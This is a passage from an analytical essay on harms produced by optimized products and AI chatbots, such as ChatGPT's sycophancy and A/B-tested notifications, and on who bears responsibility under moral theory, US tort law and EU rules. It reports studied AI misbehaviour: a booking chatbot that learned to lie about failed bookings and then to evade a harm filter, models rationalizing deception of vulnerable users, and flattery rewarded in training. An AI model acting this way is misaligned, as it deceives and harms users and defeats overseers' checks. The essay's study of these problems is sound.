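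The extent of the harm is harder to establish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and some of the people may already have been falling ill. A study by OpenAI and MIT found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most, but unhappy people may turn to it more.

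### Blind search or a model that represents the weakness

A model might represent a user's weakness and use it to choose what to write, even where no human understands why the reply works. Reinforcement learning could also find a successful reply by trial and error, as copying does, with no representation of the weakness anywhere. The user might read the same reply in both cases, but a model that represents the weakness may be able to exploit it in new ways.

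*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four aspects of manipulation that designers don't intend. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. It has intent, in the paper's sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective. The influence is covert to the degree that people don't know how the system is trying to change them, and harmful if they would have been better off without it. Carroll and colleagues add that none of this excuses the designers.

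The ticket-booking chatbot had a clear incentive to lie, because lies earned approval. The lie was covert, since the user couldn't see that the booking had failed, and harmful, since the user had no ticket. GPT-4o's flattery is less clear-cut. The thumbs-up signal used in training rewarded it, but many users noticed it at once, and whether it harmed someone depends on how that person would have been doing without it. Researchers can't easily learn whether a system influenced users by asking them, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

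Intent is the hardest of the four to test, because a language model's expectations are hard to read from its weights. The targeting experiment gives a partial answer, since a model that treats gullible users differently from independent ones must contain something that tracks the difference. But this may only be a link between certain cues and certain replies, which would not require intent.

Transfer to new situations is better evidence. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one setting often carried over to others, much as the psychologist who designed the progress bar could reuse the technique in another app.

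Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. With vulnerable users, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often justified deceiving them for their supposed benefit. This doesn't establish that the model planned to exploit a weakness, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer. The researchers suspect that the training, which had not involved written reasoning, taught the model to justify whatever had earned approval.

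El and Zou used two training methods that can be roughly compared. One used only the audience's choices, while the other also trained the model to predict what audience members thought of each message. The added training slightly raised the average lead over the untrained model, from 3.3 to 4.0 points in elections and from 4.1 to 5.0 on social media, but hardly changed it in sales. El and Zou found that the two methods had similar effects on misbehavior on average.

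Language models could make overshoot deeper as well as faster, because their knowledge lets them go beyond the small random changes that can leave blind copying stuck at a lower peak of sales. Carroll and colleagues point out that these models learn persuasive and manipulative behavior by imitating text from the internet. A model that has read many love letters and sales manuals may reach a peak that copying would never find, even if none of its developers knows the peak exists. However, if the model represents a human weakness, researchers may be able to find that representation by examining the model's internal workings.

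### What could limit AI optimizers

Developers can withdraw a bad version much faster than evolution can remove a trait. OpenAI decided within days to reverse the HH update. But it returned to a version from March that was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and which outside experts judged safer. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. One goal in a memo linked to his message was to increase daily users by 5% by year's end.

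Users may also adapt, as Google's users did when they learned to ignore bad ads. The most vocal ChatGPT users complained about the flattery right away. But Ibrahim and colleagues saw little sign of fatigue over three weeks. Participants who used the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, while their other ratings of the conversations stayed flat or declined slightly. Some people become attached instead, and after the change to GPT-5 some users felt they had lost a friend.

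AI can measure welfare, not only clicks, since a language model can read millions of conversations and look for signs of harm. Williams and colleagues used one to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognizing. A measure of welfare becomes another proxy metric once a model trains on it. Adding examples of safe behavior improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data.

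Such a measure is more reliable when developers use it only to check a finished model. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had made worse. Measuring that would require comparing randomly chosen groups, which need not be large. Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction of about a fifth of a standard deviation. By the same reasoning as for A/B tests, about 390 users per group would be enough to detect a drop of that size, far fewer than a company needs to detect a tiny rise in the number of users who return each day.

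## Who is responsible when no one intended the harm

OpenAI doesn't seem to have planned to profit from people's love of flattery, but its flattering version of ChatGPT may have left some users worse off. Responsibility for such a harm can mean deserving blame, owing the victims compensation, or having to change the product. These responsibilities can fall on different people, and intent matters much more to blame than to the other two.

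### Blame, compensation and repair

Blame depends on what people knew, wanted and should have considered. A betting company that steers its weakest players toward bad odds deserves more blame than a video company that foresees its users losing sleep, and a food manufacturer that switches its frying oil deserves none at first. People who didn't intend harm can still deserve blame if they were careless.

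Liability to compensate determines who pays for a harm. Under negligence law, people who fail to take reasonable care pay for the harm that results, even if they never thought of the danger. Strict liability doesn't require carelessness. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a flaw and explodes, an American bottler usually has to pay the injured customer, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The usual argument for this rule is that the bottler can spread the cost over all its customers and is in the best position to make safer bottles.

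Whoever can change a product has a duty to do so once there is good reason to think it harmful. A carmaker that learns of faulty brakes has to fix them even if a supplier caused the fault and no inspection could have found it. Likewise, the owner of the language app should remove its misleading progress bar even though a random search produced it.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. People can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behavior and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up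 such machines or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

His argument seems to fit the ticket-booking chatbot that learned to lie about failed bookings, since nobody had programmed the lie. It also seems to fit the owner of the language app, who couldn't have guessed that the winning progress bar would fill quickly to 90% and then slow down. But he could have guessed that selecting for long sessions would sometimes favor a variant that holds people who would rather stop. To see that it should check, a maker only needs to predict what kind of variant might win, which is much easier than predicting which one will.

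What a maker can foresee also changes over time. The first team to train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings could plausibly say it didn't expect the chatbot to start flattering people. After OpenAI's public apology in 2025, that explanation became much less convincing from any other developer.

Owners should be held responsible only for harms that a reasonable owner would have checked for. Otherwise, a defender of Matthias could object, they would be responsible for everything, since an optimizer might always find some harmful trick. Some harms will still surprise everyone, and for those Matthias is right that no one is to blame. But the owner regains control after learning what the optimizer found, and even before then someone can owe compensation.

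### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people contribute to a harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome.

Thompson preferred to judge each person by what that person contributed, knew and could have done. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had no way of knowing what happened, and subordinates who did know escape blame. He also rejected blaming the organization as a whole, because that tends to blame everyone equally or no one in particular. On his view, one official's responsibility doesn't shrink just because others were involved, and "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse.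 Akerlof and Shiller made a similar remark about Cinnabon, but as a prediction about markets, which doesn't excuse the company that got there first.

Suppose a designer proposes a harmful phone alert, an engineer builds the test, an analyst reports that use went up, and a manager has ordered that winning versions launch automatically. The designer never saw how users reacted and the analyst never saw the alert, so neither knew enough to deserve much blame. The manager knew even less about this alert, but she had decided that nobody would review winning versions before launch, and she can be held responsible for that decision even if she never heard of the alert.

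### Choosing the metric, not looking and carrying on

A hypothetical video app has a million users. A program writes notifications, tests them, learns from the results and launches whichever produces the most viewing. The winning notification, which no employee has read, barely affects most users, but 5% of all users now watch an hour longer each night than they meant to and regret it.

The managers are responsible for choosing a metric that rises just as much when people can't stop as when they are enjoying themselves. That choice alone may not deserve much blame, because every metric is an imperfect measure of what people want. They deserve more blame if they could easily have added a question about regret to the test.

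They are also responsible for not looking. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for when a failure to take a precaution is negligent:

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. In this case, 50,000 people lose an hour each night. At a modest $1 an hour, *L* is $50,000 a night. If the managers should have seen a 5% chance of such an effect, the expected loss is $2,500 a night. A $20,000 survey that would lead them to withdraw a harmful notification is then worth its cost if the notification runs for more than eight nights. Launching it for a year without a survey would be careless, even though the harm was unlikely.

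The formula requires estimates of *P* and *L*, which a firm that never looks for harm won't have. An outsider then has to decide what the firm would have estimated if it had thought about it, and a generous outsider can easily pick numbers that excuse the firm.

Continuing after seeing the survey is harder to excuse, because the loss is now nearly certain and comes to about $18 million a year. A particular manager has the report and can withdraw the notification, so she can't claim that no one was responsible or that too many people were involved to hold any one of them responsible. The case has changed from neglect to foreseen harm, or to exploitative intent if the plan now depends on people being unable to stop. Evidence is rarely this clear, but even a single flawed study, which may not oblige a firm to redesign its product, gives the firm a reason to run a better study.

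### Young's shared responsibility

Blind selection may produce a harmful product without any manager choosing a metric or ignoring a report. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about responsibility for harms of this kind, with sweatshops as one of her main examples. *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) contrasts the "liability model", which traces a harm to a wrongdoer, with a "social connection model", in which everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain an unjust process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, even if they did nothing wrong. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organize.

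Suppose snack makers copy one another's best sellers until every chip is too salty. A maker that cuts salt when the others don't may lose customers to them. On Young's account, a maker's responsibility includes working for a salt limit that applies to all of them, and supermarkets and buyers share that responsibility. Her account suits harms that come from competition, because no single firm can end them.

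One objection is that the account lets powerful firms off lightly. In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that if people are never blamed for failing in a forward-looking responsibility, they can avoid it indefinitely, since the task always lies ahead of them. Firms also have an interest in spreading responsibility widely. When a young woman sued Meta and YouTube, the companies argued that her family history and difficulties at home and school had contributed more to her problems than their platforms had.

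Young can reply that she assigns the most responsibility to those with the most power, and that she keeps the liability model for wrongdoers. But a firm can easily ignore even a large responsibility if doing so has no consequences. It would be better to combine the two models. A snack maker may deserve no blame for salt levels it inherited from decades of copying, but it does if it then spends ten years lobbying against a common limit.

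### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms, in the first of thousands of cases to reach a jury. The plaintiff, Kaley, now 20, said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The jurors also found that the companies had known of possible harm to minors and failed to warn users adequately. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

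The jurors then found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud" and awarded another $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owes $2.1 million. Negligence was enough for the compensatory award, but California law requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages.

The finding doesn't establish that anyone wanted Kaley to suffer. In California, "malice" includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so it can cover a company that foresees harm and goes ahead, as well as one that intends it. Because the finding names malice only as one alternative, it doesn't establish even this wider kind. California law also addresses the problem of many hands by making a corporation liable for punitive damages over an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent shared in the wrongdoing,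 for example by authorizing or approving it.

The jury took nine days and was not unanimous. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that in June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The companies had asked for judgment in their favor or a new trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and AP (2026) reports that YouTube followed less than a week later. The arguments on appeal come later.

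No second Los Angeles jury has tested the first jury's reasoning. The next two teenagers due for trial settled or dropped their claims. In the case after theirs, Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that settling also spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view. Settlements can therefore compensate people without establishing who knew what.

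They can also change products. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory, and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. CNA reports that $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. This condition makes sense because a company that changes its product alone might lose users to rivals.

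In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, a far larger penalty but one that has less to do with overshoot. According to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), the jury had found that Meta deceived people on Facebook about their privacy and about how it dealt with hate speech. Meta plans to appeal.

### Whether design can be separated from content

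Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by suing over design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick, a longtime critic of Meta, argues that these features can't be separated from the content. He imagines an Instagram with the same scroll, autoplay and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, he argues, so the features do harm only through the content they deliver.

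Masnick fears that plaintiffs will use the same theory against any forum or search engine that sorts what people post, which would leave Section 230 in place but make it irrelevant. He quotes the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who considers how a site presents users' posts an editorial decision and calls the line between design and publishing "illusory".

The paint example shows that autoplay needs watchable videos to do harm, but autoplay may still contribute to that harm. An A/B test can measure its contribution if both groups can watch the same videos. This works less well for a recommendation system, which exists to choose content, so Goldman's objection is more convincing there. Even a clean measurement would not settle the legal question. A legislature may want to protect editorial decisions even when some of them cause harm, because companies that fear lawsuits may remove lawful posts.

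### European rules about effects

European law depends less on a company's intent. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

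In the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, the words "or the effect" cover a company that never planned to distort people's behavior, but "purposefully" seems to require intent. The European Commission's guidelines reduce this tension by accepting that a system can learn manipulative techniques nobody intended, but courts don't have to follow the guidelines. Losing an hour of sleep may not count as significant harm, and the ban doesn't cover a snack recipe or a simple A/B test that doesn't use AI.

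The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms whether or not they use AI. Article 25, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". *Recital 67* explains that dark patterns can impair choice "either on purpose or in effect". But the article doesn't apply to practices that the EU's consumer or data protection laws already cover. Consumer law covers most dealings between businesses and consumers, so little may remain for Article 25 to cover.

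The European Commission's case against TikTok relies on other duties in the DSA. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to mental health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026, the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok had done neither adequately (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wanted changes to the basic design, such as disabling infinite scroll over time.

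Under such rules, failing to look for harm is itself a breach, and nobody has to prove what managers intended. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the DSA "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users". TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

In November the European Commission criticized TikTok's use of viewing time to choose what its feed shows. The Commission's statement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. A Greek account, advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*, adds that the feed treats repeated watching as a sign of interest,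 even when the videos may be upsetting, and gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something. The Commission thinks TikTok should stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, and test its algorithm regularly.

TikTok has rejected these findings too. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* puts the possible fine at up to 6% of global annual turnover. Neither finding is final. The Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook in July. In September, according to Eunews (2026), a Commission spokesperson said it had received no offer good enough to close the case.

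The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA*, asks whether it can be right that platforms must dissuade people from using them. The Commission could answer that it objects only to harmful use, since a platform can attract users without pushing them past the level of use that benefits them most. But distinguishing the two requires an estimate of that level. Night-time use by minors is a plausible warning sign, but it doesn't provide that estimate, and a platform could reasonably ask how much use the Commission would accept.

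### Unfairness and nuisance in American law

The main US federal consumer rule doesn't mention intent either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A company that never looked at its data can fail this test. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair, so regret and distress may not count. A company can also argue that users could have switched off the feature, though this is less convincing if they had trouble stopping.

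In December 2025, San Francisco's city attorney sued ten food makers, including Kraft Heinz and Coca-Cola, over ultra-processed food, alleging unfair business practices and public nuisance. A practice can be unfair under California's competition law without intent to harm, but proving nuisance may require more. In a 2017 lead paint case, a California appeals court required proof that the makers had promoted their paint for use inside homes while knowing of the hazard. If judges apply the same standard to food, the nuisance claim will depend on company records, which are much less extensive for food than for tobacco.

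In the social media litigation, a California appeals court also agreed with a lower court that four school districts can't pursue negligence and nuisance claims against the platforms, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. That doesn't decide San Francisco's case, since a city attorney sues for the public, while a school district seeks to recover its own losses.

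Tracing the harm is another obstacle for people who want compensation. In August 2025 a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a young man's suit against food makers because he hadn't linked his diabetes and liver disease to particular products. A rule requiring less salt or sugar in a whole category of food need not depend on proof that a particular company's product made a particular person ill.

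### Objective standards for AI

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address the many legal rules that depend on what the person who caused a harm intended. If AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, companies could escape those rules by having a program do what an employee would otherwise do. They would close this loophole by judging AI by objective standards of conduct, such as reasonable care or strict liability. The law could also presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions.

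The duties would fall on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program, not on the program itself. In copyright, for example, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether a company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of copying, instead of examining each output for infringement. Applying the same test to compulsive use would mean asking whether a company had checked its winning variants and guarded against known tricks.

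A skeptic could object that nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires of a company that uses an optimizer. Courts can judge a driver by what drivers normally do, but if every platform launches winning variants without reviewing them, the normal practice may itself be careless. Judges can reject an industry's habits as unreasonable, but they would then have to set a standard for technology they may understand poorly. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays however careful it was, but it may discourage useful products as well as harmful ones.

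Presuming intent makes sense for deciding who pays for harm, but a court that punishes a company for an intention it only presumed may in fact be punishing carelessness. Ayres and Balkin also argue that rules about intent exist partly to protect human freedom, for example by letting journalists make honest mistakes, and that programs have no such freedom to lose. But people have an interest in what programs tell them, and a company that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse to discuss anything painful.

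The premise that AI models lack intentions may become outdated. Some researchers already use "intent" for a system that plans how to influence people, and future models may fit that description better. This would not matter much to the proposal to judge models by a standard of conduct, because a court could apply that standard without finding out whether a model has intentions.

### One automated test under each rule

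The table applies these rules to the video app before anyone has looked at the effect of the winning notification, and again after managers have seen the survey and kept the notification. The entries are judgments about a hypothetical case, not settled law.

| Rule | Before anyone looks | After managers see the data and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Some, for the metric and for not checking | Much more |
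| Negligence | Likely, if a reasonable firm would have checked | Very likely |
| Punitive damages in California | Unlikely | Possible, if a senior manager consciously disregarded the danger |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Possible, if the technique is manipulative and the harm significant | Same test, easier to prove |
| DSA, Article 25 | Possible, unless consumer law already applies | Same test, easier to prove |
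| DSA risk duties | Breach, for not assessing the risk | Breach, if the firm does too little to reduce it |
| US unfairness | Possible, if the injury is substantial | Same test, easier to prove |
| Ayres and Balkin | Depends on the precautions taken | Fails a standard of reasonable care |

The risk duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they would cover the app in the example only if it were far larger.

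Rules based on a product's effects apply whether or not the firm knew about the harm, although proof is easier once the firm has data. Punitive damages depend on what the firm knew, which gives it a reason not to find out. Suppose managers suspect that a notification is harmful and estimate a 10% chance that a user will sue and win. A user who wins gets $3 million in compensation, plus $3 million in punitive damages if the firm had seen data showing the harm and kept the notification. A study costs $50,000, and withdrawing the notification costs $400,000 in profit.

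| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep it without looking | 10% × $3 million = $300,000 |
| Study it and keep it | $50,000 + 10% × $6 million = $650,000 |
| Study it and withdraw it | $50,000 + $400,000 = $450,000 |

Not checking whether the notification causes harm is the cheapest choice for the firm. If courts treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, not checking would cost $600,000, which is more than paying for the study and withdrawing the notification. But someone would have to prove in court that the managers suspected something. A duty to assess risks, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), avoids that problem because the firm has to check even if it suspects nothing.

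A firm under such a duty may still run the weakest study the rules allow. The news app's satisfaction survey, for example, was too small to detect the losses that added up from one launch to the next. A regulator would therefore have to check whether a study was large enough to detect the harm and whether the firm compared its product with an old version or only with last week's.
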